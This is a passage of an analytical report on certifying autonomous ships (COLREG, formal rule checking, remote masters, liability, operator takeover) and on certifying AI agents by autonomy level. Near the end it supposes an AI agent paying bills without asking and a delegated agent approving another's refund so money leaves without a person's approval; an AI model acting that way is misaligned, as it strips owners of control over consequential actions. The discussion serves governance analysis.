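One argument for amending COLREG is that, according to Marine Link, it allows only narrow exemptions, for vessels of special construction or purpose that can't comply with the rules on lights, shapes and sound signals. It has no general provision for equivalents, so a flag State has an uncertain legal basis for accepting cameras as equivalent to a human lookout, and a voluntary code cannot amend the treaty. There is also a precedent for amendment, because governments added the passage about ships detected "by radar alone" in 1960, after a series of accidents involving ships that used radar.

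Marine Link would go further and add an annex with technical requirements for autonomous systems, including the distances at which they must detect other ships and the points at which they must act. Porathe opposes putting numbers in the rules and thinks precision belongs in the software, because a text that tried to quantify every situation would be very long and still miss some. Ships and training also change over time, and courts need wording general enough to judge negligence.

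Porathe is right about COLREG itself, which has to work for yachts as well as tankers. But if software suppliers choose every number, their choices can conflict. One supplier might program a give-way ship to turn at four miles, while another might program a stand-on ship to treat inaction at five miles as a failure to act. Each choice is defensible, but when the two ships meet, the stand-on ship always manoeuvres first. IMO could prevent this by issuing guidance, for autonomous ships only, on how long their software should stand on before acting. Guidance would also be much easier than a treaty to revise as evidence came in.

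The proposal for special lights is instead meant to help people on other ships. Porathe would have a ship in autonomous mode show a masthead light in purple, a colour with no other use at sea, and add an "A" to its symbol on other ships' electronic charts. Other sailors could then allow for the fact that it might judge fog differently than they do. Marine Link also favours special lights, shapes and sound signals, and a mark in the ship's broadcast data.

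But an officer who knows that a ship showing the purple light will always obey the rules may be tempted to cut across in front of it. A special light could also lead people to expect different rules for autonomous ships, although the Code gives them no privilege. And the light would have to follow the mode of one function, collision avoidance. The invented container ship would need to switch it off whenever a remote operator took over that function, and knowing that the mooring system was autonomous would not help. The mark on the chart would be easy to try and to withdraw, so it seems the better place to start.

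Neither the light nor the mark would show what the ship is about to do, which is often what matters. Porathe retells a collision in the English Channel in which the ferry St. Germain, bound for Dover, turned slowly to port to run down the outside of the traffic lanes. The pilot of a bulk carrier thought it was the regular ferry about to cross ahead, and began a series of small turns to starboard to give way. The ferry kept turning, the ships collided, and the ferry sank, killing several passengers. The pilot misread the ferry's turn even though both ships had people on the bridge and the pilot knew which ferry it was.

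Porathe therefore also recommends that autonomous ships broadcast their intended route and the vessels they have detected. In a 2014 simulator study of the Humber Estuary in England, 11 bridge officers, pilots, harbour masters and traffic controllers were positive overall about seeing other ships' intended routes. The study was small and measured opinions, not collisions. Still, sharing routes could keep ships from entering a COLREG encounter, and it would help crewed ships as much as autonomous ones.

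### Turning the rules into logic

The simplest way to test collision-avoidance software is to run it through a fixed list of encounters. One widely used list, drawn up by the Japanese researcher Imazu in 1987, has 22 encounters, 18 of which involve more than one other ship. A fixed list makes programs easy to compare, but a supplier can tune a program to pass it.

The other ships' behavior in the simulation matters as much as the list. In *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, the other ships move only in straight lines, so they never give way, even when they should. Software that trains against them gets no practice at the main skill in Rule 17, which is to hold its course while the other ship gives way.

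Judging thousands of runs by eye is impractical, so researchers write the rules as formulas that a computer can check. They use temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, in which **G** means "always" and **F** means "at some point", with an optional time limit. A simplified form of the crossing rule might be:

**G** ( crossing → **F**[0, T] turn to starboard **and** **F**[0, 2T] no risk of collision )

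Under the formal rule, a ship that has to give way in a crossing encounter must turn to starboard within a time T, and the risk of collision must be gone within twice that time. The two deadlines come from *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), which adapts a formal version of the rules by Krasowski and Althoff. T replaces the vague phrase "ample time", but somebody still has to choose its value.

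The choice of T can decide whether the software passes. Suppose the clock starts when the two ships in the crossing example are six miles apart, and the software turns sharply about six minutes later, at four miles. It has broken the rule if T is four minutes but passed if T is eight. A test report is therefore of little use unless it gives the value of T.

Formal versions of the rules also have to cover ships that break them. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) has separate formulas for giving way in crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters, one for standing on, and an emergency rule that requires a last-minute manoeuvre if the other vessel does not act. The duty to give way begins only after the encounter has lasted at least as long as the ship's reaction time, so a momentary radar error doesn't count as a breach. The software learns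 by trial and error but may choose only manoeuvres that pass a check against the formulas, which gives a much stronger assurance than a high score. That assurance covers only compliance with those formulas in encounters between two power-driven ships on the open sea, and excludes fog, fishing boats and narrow channels.

In real use, a ship never knows exactly what another vessel will do next. *Staying on Spec* (2026) addresses this with a monitor that checks compliance while the ship is sailing. The monitor uses recorded data to compute the positions the other vessel could soon reach. If the ship would be obeying the rule in all of these cases, the monitor can report compliance with some confidence. If it would be obeying the rule in only some of them, compliance can't yet be determined. Such a monitor would fit the Code's aim of having systems detect their own limits, and its log would give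 surveyors better evidence than an absence of collisions.

### Searching for failures, and meeting several ships

Even simple encounters have too many variations to test them all. If the other ship can approach from 36 directions, on 36 courses and at five speeds, there are 6,480 possible encounters with one ship and about 21 million with two. At one second per simulation, the encounters with two ships would take eight months to run, without including wind, fog or course changes by the other ships.

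*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* uses a search program to find encounters in which the software breaks one of three give-way rules, rather than sampling encounters evenly. A rule written in temporal logic can yield a score as well as a yes or no. If the software meets its deadline with a minute to spare in one encounter and ten seconds in the next, the search program concentrates on encounters like the second until it finds a breach. The software is then trained on the encounters that the search finds.

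Searching for breaches is a much tougher test than a fixed list of scenarios. A flag State could also run its own search with its own settings, so the supplier would not know the test cases in advance. But finding no breach proves only that this search, with this budget, found none. And if the search and the training keep using the same formulas, the software will become very good at satisfying those formulas, including any mistakes in them.

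With several ships, even a perfect program may have to break a rule. Suppose the container ship has one vessel approaching from starboard, to which it must give way, and another from port, for which it must hold its course and speed. It can't do both. *Staying on Spec* notes that COLREG always specifies encounters between two vessels, so it doesn't rank the two duties. Good seamanship generally means giving way to the first ship early enough that the second never becomes a problem, but this is hard to test.

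*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) offers a way to examine such cases. Each ship gets three scores against every other ship, for collision, for its duty to give way and for its duty to stand on. Five ships therefore produce 60 scores. The collision score is the highest relative speed at which the two ships touch, so a scrape at two knots counts as less serious than a crash at 20. The method treats the encounter as a mathematical game, in which each ship's best move depends on what the others do. "Posetal" means that a ship's aims are only partly ranked. A ship can put avoiding a collision above standing on, for example, and leave other pairs of aims unranked.

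The separate scores are useful to a regulator because, if a program failed to stand on for one ship in order to give way to another, they would show which duty it sacrificed and by how much. A single total would hide that. The flag State would still have to approve the ranking, which is a decision about safety and partly about law, and engineers should not make it alone.

### At sea, and in court

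Trials at sea can show whether the radar and cameras find a wooden boat in a choppy sea or recognise a trawler's lights against a lit-up town, which these simulations mostly assume. Only trials with real boats and real whistles can test Rule 5 convincingly, but they are too dangerous for the late stages of Rule 17. For those, a trial crew can feed the software a simulated ship that does not give way and let the real ship dodge it in empty water. This tests the decision and the steering but not the sensors. Because the sensors are tested in separate runs, the trials can miss a weakness that appears only when everything operates together, such as a camera that loses its target during a hard turn.

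Trials also have trouble reproducing how badly other ships behave, because the officers who take part know the trial's purpose and probably follow the rules more carefully than usual. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which violations of COLREG were the largest contributing factor. An autonomous ship would encounter such violations even if it never broke a rule itself.

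A program that passes formal tests, sea trials and a deliberate search for situations that make it fail has shown that it can handle open-water encounters like the ones tested, given the numbers chosen to define "early" and "clear". This is good evidence, and more than anyone collects about most human officers, but it will carry less weight after a collision. Under Rule 2, nothing in COLREG excuses an owner or master from the consequences of neglecting a precaution that ordinary seamanship required. A court could therefore accept that the software met every deadline in its formulas and still find that a competent officer would have slowed down ten minutes earlier.

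## Who is in charge when nobody is on board, and can they take over in time?

After a collision, a court looks for the person responsible for the ship. On an ordinary cargo ship this is the master, the captain who lives on board. An autonomous ship may have nobody on board, but under the Code it still has a human master, and people ashore should be ready to take over from the software at any time. It is much easier for a company to appoint a master than to keep somebody ready to take over.

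### What the law of the sea expects

Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires a flag State to ensure that each of its ships is "in the charge of a master and officers" with appropriate qualifications. The crew's qualifications and numbers must also suit the ship's type, size, machinery and equipment.

Article 94 doesn't specify where the master has to be. Its drafters surely pictured someone on the ship, but "in the charge of" describes authority, which a person can have from a distance. One could even argue that the appropriate number of crew for some ships is zero. The article also requires flag States to conform to generally accepted international rules, so a binding MASS Code would strengthen the case for a master ashore.

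Article 98 is harder to satisfy from an office. It obliges a flag State to require its masters to help anyone found at sea in danger of being lost, to go to the rescue of people in distress, and to assist the other ship after a collision. A master need not put the ship, crew or passengers in serious danger, and need answer a distress call only as far as can reasonably be expected. An owner might argue that very little can be expected of a ship with nobody on board to pull a swimmer out of the water.

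Chapter 21 of the Code partly answers that argument. Each ship should have its own plan that enables the master to help people in distress. Rescue equipment should be safe to use without a crew, and survivors should have shelter and a way to talk to the remote operations centre. In practice, this might mean a boarding ladder that an operator can lower from shore, and an unlocked cabin with water and a radio. If a swimmer is too exhausted to climb the ladder, an uncrewed ship may be able to do little more than keep a camera on them and call for help.

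### One master at a time

In paragraph 8.7.3 of the Code, IMO calls for a human master in every mode of operation, with the means to intervene when necessary. Paragraph 14.2.1 adds the details:

- The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre.
- If there are "crew or persons on board", the master should be on board too.
- Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any given time.
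- A master who takes command from ashore should first have enough time and information to understand the ship's situation.

The invented container ship leaves port with a master and two sailors, and a boat later collects all three. If the master ashore takes command while the sailors are waiting for the boat, nobody on board is in command. If the first master keeps command until everyone has left, the ship's master is briefly in a small boat with no controls. The Code doesn't settle exactly when command should pass. Handing over as the last person steps off seems the least bad choice, provided that the master ashore has already been following the ship for half an hour or so.

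Read literally, the rule about "persons" on board would also require an uncrewed ship to have a master on board as soon as it picks up survivors, although under chapter 21 those survivors are plainly meant to talk to a centre ashore. IMO presumably had planned visitors and crew in mind. One added sentence in the binding version could fix this.

According to IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024), delegations debating what a master ashore can hand to others agreed that a master can delegate certain tasks but not overriding responsibility and authority. One delegation thought that IMO's existing safety management rules imply a master on board. Others worried that a master ashore could lose contact with a crewed ship. One suggestion was that a person on board with a master's qualifications could take on the master's tasks until the link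 returned. Keeping the master on board with the crew avoids most of that problem.

The safety committee decided in May 2026 that it did not need separate provisions on delegation "at this stage", according to IMO's report of the session. Each flag State therefore has to work out which of a master's tasks a remote operator can perform.

The Code limits each ship to one master at a time, but nothing in chapter 14 stops a company from naming the same person as master of four ships, and article 94 doesn't clearly forbid it either. Sharing a master would save money, but that person might have to deal with a fire on one ship while another received a distress call. The flag State could prevent this arrangement when it approves the ship's manning, and probably should for ships that sail without a crew.

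A conventional master sleeps a few steps from the bridge and stays in command for months. If masters ashore work eight-hour shifts, a ten-day voyage has 30 shifts and 29 changes of command. Some delegations in the joint working group saw frequent changes as a challenge. Ferry companies commonly make them, but a ferry's new master can walk around the ship and talk to its crew. A company could instead keep one master in command for the whole voyage, sleeping at the centre and getting up when needed, but few people would want a shore job that kept them in the building for ten days.

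### Liability and the operator's legal status

Naming a master does not determine who pays for an accident. CMI (2024), a paper by the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, explains that IMO's liability treaties cover only pollution, wreck removal, and death or injury of passengers. The treaties impose strict liability for these, so a victim doesn't have to prove fault. For other kinds of liability, countries' laws may differ considerably.

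A 1910 convention makes a ship liable for collision damage caused by its fault. In early 2025, a small group of the association's members met twice to consider whether the convention would work for autonomous ships, and they thought it mostly would (CMI, 2025). The convention refers to the "fault of the vessel", so a court could find fault without identifying a careless person.

The hard cases involve failures that nobody could have prevented. Fault implies that somebody could and should have acted differently, and some members worried that autonomous ships would cause more collisions in which nobody was at fault. Suppose the container ship loses its satellite link and hits a trawler, and investigators never find out why. If a court decides that the cause is unknown, each owner bears their own loss, which is ruinous for the trawler's owner and minor for the container ship's. If it decides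 that both ships were at fault but can't establish the shares, the owners split the liability equally. The group's general view was that equal sharing could also apply when the cause is an unidentified programming error.

Strict liability would protect the trawler's owner better, and one State raised it at the May session for ships with higher levels of autonomy. The lawyers' main objection was that the 1910 convention is based on fault, so a country bound by it could not simply impose no-fault liability. The country's law could not presume that the autonomous ship was to blame either, though a judge could still infer fault from the ship's strange behaviour. Some members also thought strict liability would punish owners for investing in technology that might reduce accidents, or make them pay for a crewed ship's mistakes. A court could address the second concern by reducing the payment when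 the other ship was careless.

The better argument for strict liability is that victims will struggle to prove fault. Evidence about the software's decision will be in the ship's logs. Paragraph 9.10.5 calls for the company to give those logs to the flag State and accident investigators, but doesn't mention the other ship's owner. The lawyers agreed that investigators will need software whose decisions they can explain, and some also wanted rules on which documents the parties must disclose. A victim could sue the software supplier under other laws, and the convention that caps maritime claims protects shipowners but not suppliers. Such suits are already possible against equipment makers but seem rare, perhaps because they are hard to win.

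Friedman raises the stranger possibility that a spill caused purely by software might not count as pollution under UNCLOS, which treats pollution as something that humans introduce into the sea. A court seems unlikely to accept this argument, because people chose to send the ship to sea and a person is its master.

The legal status of remote operators is also unclear. The Code defines "onboard crew" by physical presence and puts remote operators in a separate category, but doesn't specify whether they are seafarers. This could matter after a collision on the high seas, because under article 97 of UNCLOS only the flag State or the person's own country may prosecute the master or anyone else "in the service of the ship". Suppose a Filipino operator in Rotterdam causes such a collision while steering a ship registered in Liberia. The Netherlands, where the mistake happened, may be able to prosecute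 only if remote operators are not in the ship's service.

A flag State may also have trouble inspecting a centre in another country. One delegation in the joint working group pointed out that a centre, unlike a ship, cannot count as an extension of the flag State's territory. IMO's Legal Committee had already concluded that the two countries would need to make arrangements with each other, and the joint group saw no need to take the matter further. Some delegations wanted to involve the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for workers' rights, but the group agreed that this would need a concrete proposal first.

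In 2024, according to CMI, the Legal Committee broadly agreed to study liability in depth, preferably once the Code was finished. It had not begun by its April 2026 session. The *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, reports that the committee updated its timetable but rejected a proposal for a working group at its next session, which it considered premature until the safety committee had made more progress. The safety committee adopted the Code a month later, which removed that reason for waiting.

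### What remote operators have to know

A remote operator is a "qualified person" who operates some or all of a ship's functions from a centre. Paragraph 14.4.2 sets the requirements of STCW, the treaty on seafarers' training, as the minimum qualification. Operators should also be trained in remote operation and in the systems they use, and should get to know each ship before operating it. If the ship has a crew, operators and crew should practise for emergencies together.

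Paragraph 14.1.2 is far less definite, because under it a flag State "may" consider STCW's training and watchkeeping standards for the roles in a centre. This makes STCW optional, while the other paragraph treats it as a minimum. The two are compatible if operators must be as competent as STCW officers but the flag State can choose other courses and watch routines. But a lenient flag State could cite 14.1.2 to justify much lower standards.

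Paragraph 14.1.3 allows a flag State to treat the centre as a location "directly associated" with the ship's bridge or part of its engine room. The phrase comes from STCW, which requires the officer on watch to be on the bridge or in a directly associated place such as the chartroom. If an office hundreds of miles away counts as such a place, the watchkeeping rules can apply to the people in it without amending the treaty.

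This legal fiction is useful because it could give operators the same rest hours as officers. But an officer who steps out of the chartroom can look through the windows, hear a whistle and feel the ship slam into a wave, while an operator has only what the sensors transmit. At the May session, one delegation objected that nobody had enough experience of these centres to decide the question and wanted to assess it during the experience-building phase, but the working group kept both paragraphs. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* describes the wording on STCW as a decision "for the present".

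IMO plans to introduce mandatory standards in three steps. It first put general provisions in the voluntary Code. During the experience-building phase, it will develop guidance on training, certification and watchkeeping for crews on board and people ashore. Later it will write the mandatory standards, in an instrument it has yet to choose. The committee also moved a Saudi Arabian proposal on the interaction between humans and automation to the experience-building phase. Flag States that certify ships before the guidance appears will have to set their own standards for operators.

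The supply of operators may also become a problem. Officers qualify under STCW partly through time at sea. Paragraph 14.5.1 lets a flag State count remote work as sea service when operators renew a certificate, but not when they apply for a first one. This works while centres can hire experienced officers, but if most ships eventually sailed without crews, there would be few places left to get sea time.

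### A certificate for every ship and a plan for all of them

Under paragraph 5.3.1, a remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Surveyors test the centre together with that ship, and the record attached to the certificate lists the quality of the communication link and restrictions such as the number of control stations. A centre that runs five ships under three flags therefore has five certificates from three authorities.

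Separate certificates make sense because a centre that is compatible with one ship may not be compatible with another. But they leave nobody responsible for the centre as a whole. Suppose one flag State withdraws its certificate because the centre's back-up power failed. Under paragraph 5.6.2, that State should review the other certificates it has issued to the centre, but it need not tell the other two flag States, whose ships rely on the same power supply. Requiring the centre to notify every flag State would close this gap with little extra work.

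Each ship also has a minimum safe manning document, which lists the people needed to run it and whether each should be on board or ashore. The centre needs one for every ship it operates. If five ships' documents each require one navigation operator on every watch, the company could roster five people or count one person towards all five.

Under paragraph 5.9.4, a centre that operates several ships should have a plan covering watches and other tasks for all of them, and every flag State that issued one of the ships' manning documents should approve the plan. The strictest flag State therefore has some influence over the others, because it can refuse a plan that gives its ship's operator too much to do.

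The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. MUNIN, an EU-funded research project on uncrewed cargo ships that ended in 2015, designed its shore centre for one operator to monitor six ships. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often the ships need help and how long each case takes.

### Handing over and overriding

Control of a ship is separate from command of it. If traffic builds up and a remote operator takes over collision avoidance from the software, control passes to the operator but the master stays the same. Paragraph 18.2.5 covers transfers of control between centres, control stations and the ship. Whoever takes control should receive all the necessary information, it should not be possible to steer the ship from two places at once, and both the ship and the centre should show clearly who has control. The transfer should also work during a failure or emergency.

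The most dangerous mistake is for each side to think that the other has control. If the link fails halfway through a transfer, the screen ashore might show that the bridge has control while the screen on the bridge shows that the shore does. A safer design keeps the final record of who is in control on the ship's computer. The side handing over keeps control until the computer has accepted the side taking over, and a screen that loses contact shows "unknown" instead of the last status it received.

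An override is for when there is no time for an orderly transfer of control. On the bridge, the override that section 16.5 calls for could be a switch that disconnects the software from the rudder and engine. From shore, the override is a message, so it can bypass the navigation software but can't reach the ship if the link is down. In that case, the fallback state has to protect the ship.

The Code doesn't set an order of priority among the locations that have an override. If an officer on the bridge and an operator ashore both use the override and then steer in different directions, the ship needs a rule for whose commands take effect. Giving priority to the master's location would fit the principle that one person is responsible.

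### How quickly people can take over

Under paragraph 8.7.2, the crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software "without risk to the outcome of the task". Nobody can meet this standard literally, since every takeover carries some risk. Paragraph 8.7.4 more realistically calls for "ample time and sufficient information". A button can transfer control in a second, but the operator still has to work out which vessels are nearby, what the software was trying to do and why it stopped.

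In the crossing encounter from the previous section, two ships approach each other at about 20 knots on a collision course. Suppose the container ship's software can no longer handle the encounter and sounds an alarm, and the operator needs some time before starting a turn. The table shows how sharply the ship then has to turn to pass one mile clear, ignoring the time the turn takes.

| Time before the operator acts | Alarm at 6 miles | Alarm at 3 miles |
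|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20° | 44° |
| 4 minutes | 25° | 73° |
| 6 minutes | 29° | 157° |
| 10 minutes | 43° | Ships have already collided |

A slow takeover matters little when the alarm comes early, but after a late alarm, an operator who takes six minutes instead of one has to almost turn the ship round rather than make an ordinary manoeuvre. Rødseth and Wennersberg thought a remote operator would very likely need less than a minute. That may be right for an alert operator who has been following the ship, but the Code gives no figure for takeover time, and an average would be misleading.

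In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took back control of an automated car when prompted, with no emergency. The typical time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the car and about 6 seconds for those reading a magazine, but individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to about 26. A system designed around the typical driver would have given the slowest far too little time. Ships usually allow minutes instead of seconds, so these figures don't carry over, but ship operators' response times probably vary widely too. They may vary even more when an operator first has to remember which of several ships needs attention.

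### Boredom and overload

Watching a reliable machine is also tedious, and people do it badly. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, studying why British radar operators missed targets, asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half-hour of a two-hour watch. An operator watching a reliable ship on a quiet ocean has a similar task and a longer shift. As the software improves, the operator has less to notice and gets less practice at steering.

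The Code addresses this mainly in chapter 13, on alerts. If the system alerts the operator when something needs attention, the operator doesn't have to watch a screen constantly. Where practicable, each situation should produce only one alert, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose what to do. The system should minimize alerts, especially urgent ones, and send each to the person responsible for that task. The master should receive alerts at all times. Perhaps the most valuable provision is the alert in paragraph 13.4.1.4 for a critical system that is about to leave its design domain, because it can warn the operator earlier.

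Good alerts would help with any problem the system can detect, but not when a camera misreads a trawler's lights and the system reports no problem. Only an attentive person might catch that error, and alerts make it easier to stop paying attention. The Code also calls for watch duties that "maintain operational attentiveness", without explaining how. One way is to have operators steer each ship by hand for part of every watch. This keeps them practised and awake, but it replaces some hours of software control with hours in which a person can make mistakes.

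Giving an operator more ships also reduces boredom, up to a point. Suppose each ship needs help once every eight hours, for 20 minutes. An operator with one ship then spends over seven and a half hours of an eight-hour shift just watching. With more ships, two may need help at once. The table shows how often a ship needs help when everyone who could respond is already busy, assuming that ships need help independently of each other.

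| Arrangement | Chance that nobody is free |
|---|---|
| One operator, two ships | 4% |
| One operator, three ships | 8% |
| One operator, six ships | 19% |
| Two operators sharing six ships | 1.6% |

With six ships, the lone operator would have about one overlapping call per shift, so it's hard to describe that person as "always" prepared to take over. Two operators who share six ships do much better than two who look after three each. The Code allows for this kind of sharing, because paragraph 13.4.2 calls for a way to pass one ship's alerts to another station. But both operators then have to know all six ships well enough to take over any of them.

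Calls will not always be independent. A fog bank or a satellite failure could affect all six ships in the same few minutes, and then two operators would be too few. Under paragraph 13.4.4, any abnormal situation involving more than one ship should count as an alarm, but the centre would still need more people to respond. A manning plan should include staff the centre can call in and limit how many ships one team has in the same waters.

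A flag State could test all this before it approves the plan. It could ask for unannounced takeover drills, some in the last hour of a night shift, with each operator supervising the full number of ships. The drills could run in a simulator or on real ships in empty water. Examiners would record how long the operator took to make the first sensible manoeuvre, and whether it was the right one. If no takeover in 60 drills took more than six minutes, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 20 would take longer, at least in conditions like those of the drills. The software would then need to sound its alarm early enough that an operator who took six minutes would still have room for a moderate turn. In the crossing example, that means sounding it at six miles rather than three.

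## How would AI agents be certified by level of autonomy?

IMO left levels of autonomy out of its Code, but a prominent proposal for certifying AI agents relies on them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent from 1 to 5 by how much it involves its user, and proposes that an independent body certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. This scale is clearer than IMO's four degrees, but it still gives one level to an agent that may do several different jobs.

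### Five levels, defined by what the user does

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. The user is the person or AI agent that makes the initial request. To show that the level is a design choice, they describe an agent five times, keeping its model, tools and computer the same. Each time, the user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

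| Level | User's role | How the work gets done | Control the agent must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises articles | It acts only when the user calls on it or approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | They edit a plan together and split the tasks | Either can hand control to the other, and both can see progress |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, asking the user about sources and direction | A way to give detailed feedback |
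| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, stopping only when it needs something like a password or a decision on the report's format | Approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report while the user can read a log | An emergency off switch |

An agent's level of autonomy is separate from its capability. A very capable agent is at a low level if it has to consult its user before each action, and a weak one can be at level 5 if its job is simple. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. A program that does calculations in the background all day, unsupervised, has high autonomy but low agency, because it can only calculate.

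A higher level of autonomy is not necessarily better. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. One exception is an agent in a sealed test environment, where its mistakes can't affect the outside world.

### Certificates and autonomy cases

An autonomy certificate would be a digital document stating the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. The developer would store it with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. Someone combining agents from several companies could then avoid building a team entirely of level 1 agents, which would all wait for instructions.

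Feng and colleagues also hope that certificates would improve AI companies' safety frameworks. Some of these frameworks use a model's ability to complete certain tasks by itself, such as earning money, as a threshold for risk. Under such a test, a level 5 agent that earns money alone looks more dangerous than a level 4 agent that needs one click of approval to do the same, although the risks are similar.

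To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. It is modeled on the safety case, a similar argument that a system is safe in a given context. The issuer, perhaps a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run its own private tests before granting the certificate or sending the case back.

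An autonomy case can support a safety case, for instance by showing that an agent will always consult someone before it acts in a high-stakes setting. But an autonomy case doesn't show that the agent is safe, because a level 3 agent can consult its user and get bad advice.

Changing the agent or its environment can invalidate the certificate. A new tool for editing databases, for example, creates new situations in which the agent may need approval. The developer would then repeat the certification procedure, with a quicker review for minor updates. Feng and colleagues don't define "minor". The definition matters because a developer who adjusts an agent's prompts every week could need 52 renewals a year.

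### What the proposal leaves untested

Feng and colleagues report no experiments. They support the levels with the worked example and a table that assigns products to levels based on their public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025. Microsoft Copilot is at level 1, for example, and the coding agent Devin is at level 4. They did not check whether different people would assign the same product to the same level, or try out a certificate or an autonomy case.

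One proposed test is called assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if its results reach a chosen pass mark, it is at level 5. If not, the user starts approving and rejecting its actions, as at level 4. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice, as at level 3, and so on until the agent passes. The agent is assigned the level that matches the help it needed.

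An agent's certified level can depend on the pass mark. Suppose an agent completes 85% of the tasks alone, 92% with approvals and 97% with advice. It would be certified at level 5 if the pass mark were 80%, level 4 if it were 90%, and level 3 if it were 95%.

A more serious problem is that the test partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues set out to keep separate from autonomy. The test would correctly identify an agent whose developers made it wait for approval, because that agent would stall in the first round. But an agent that pays the wrong bills without asking anyone would also fail until a user stepped in, so it would get a low level of autonomy even though nothing stops it from acting alone.

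Certifying an agent as "no higher than level 4" needs a different test, which counts how often the agent should have asked for approval but didn't. If the agent took 3,000 consequential actions without missing a request, the tester could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000. Running that many trials is feasible for software, but the tasks would have to resemble the agent's real work. The tester would also have to decide which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues say it is an open question how an agent can reliably identify them.

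### One agent under several schemes

Suppose an AI agent keeps the books for a small company. It edits the company's files freely, delegates jobs such as chasing missing invoices to other agents, and asks the owner before paying a bill.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares four scales of autonomy, including the one by Feng and colleagues and one from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy. The bookkeeping agent might get these grades.

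| Scale | What it grades | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How much of the work the system does alone | 3 of 5 | It does most tasks alone but needs a person for critical decisions |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | 4 of 5 | It leads the work, with guidance from a person |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 4 of 5 | The owner only approves consequential actions |
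| OECD | Who can approve or stop an action | Low for payments, medium or high for file edits | Payments wait for approval; edits go ahead unless somebody is watching and stops them |

The OECD's scale is the most informative because it can grade each action separately. The other three give the agent a single grade, and a grade of 4 does not show that the agent can overwrite all of the company's files.

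On Mirsky's scale, which runs from 0 to 5, a level 3 agent has to recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places its agents at level 2 because they lacked this ability, although they sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves. The bookkeeping agent would also be at level 2 if it asked about payments only because a fixed rule required it to. If it learned to notice a suspicious invoice and refer it to the owner, it would rise to level 3, whereas an agent that consults its user more moves down on the scale by Feng and colleagues.

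The oil company ExxonMobil grades AI agents on two scales. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one scale for what an agent can do, from C1 to C5, and another for what the company allows it to do, from A1 to A5. The capability grade caps the permission grade, which reviewers then lower until the risk is acceptable. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4, but the company runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another system advises engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but may only make recommendations, which is A2.

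The bookkeeping agent would probably be at C4. At A3, each action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it, or some other safeguard. A person approves payments, and the company can reverse file edits if it keeps backups. Without backups, the agent would no longer qualify for A3, even though the agent and the owner's role in its work would be the same.

The permission scale therefore mixes supervision with reversibility. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) avoids this by adapting the five autonomy levels and adding five levels of agency. The paper treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it.

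Zheng and colleagues say future work will examine how much reviewers' judgements vary. Until then, nobody knows whether a second ExxonMobil reviewer would also have chosen A3.

### When agents hand work to other agents

Delegation is the biggest problem for the scale by Feng and colleagues, because the scale allows an agent's user to be another AI agent. Suppose the bookkeeping agent gives a refund job to a second agent, also certified at level 4. The second agent asks its user before sending money, but its user is the bookkeeping agent, which could approve the refund. Money would then leave the account without a person's approval, and both agents could still be behaving as certified. An issuer could prevent this by requiring a person to give certain approvals.

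ExxonMobil grades the group of agents as a whole. In its data repair system, each specialised agent is at C3, but together they reach C4 because they can find a fault, diagnose it and fix it. This works when one company controls all the agents, but the bookkeeping agent might hand work to another firm's agent, which the company can't inspect.

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, argues that a single scale of autonomy cannot classify work done by many agents. Osmani would rate the freedom given to one agent separately from orchestration, which ranges from one agent on one task to a coordinating agent that keeps assigning work from a queue. The bookkeeping agent could then be fairly restricted when it pays bills and still rank high on orchestration.

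### Authority without a single level

Google DeepMind researchers have also moved away from a single scale. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文*, their *Nature* article describes an agent along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They reason that a system that only plays a board game and one that can make payments can both count as agents.

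Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats autonomy as one of many parts of an agent's authority, alongside its permissions, spending limits, approvals and right to delegate. The person or organisation behind the agent sets an upper limit on all of these.

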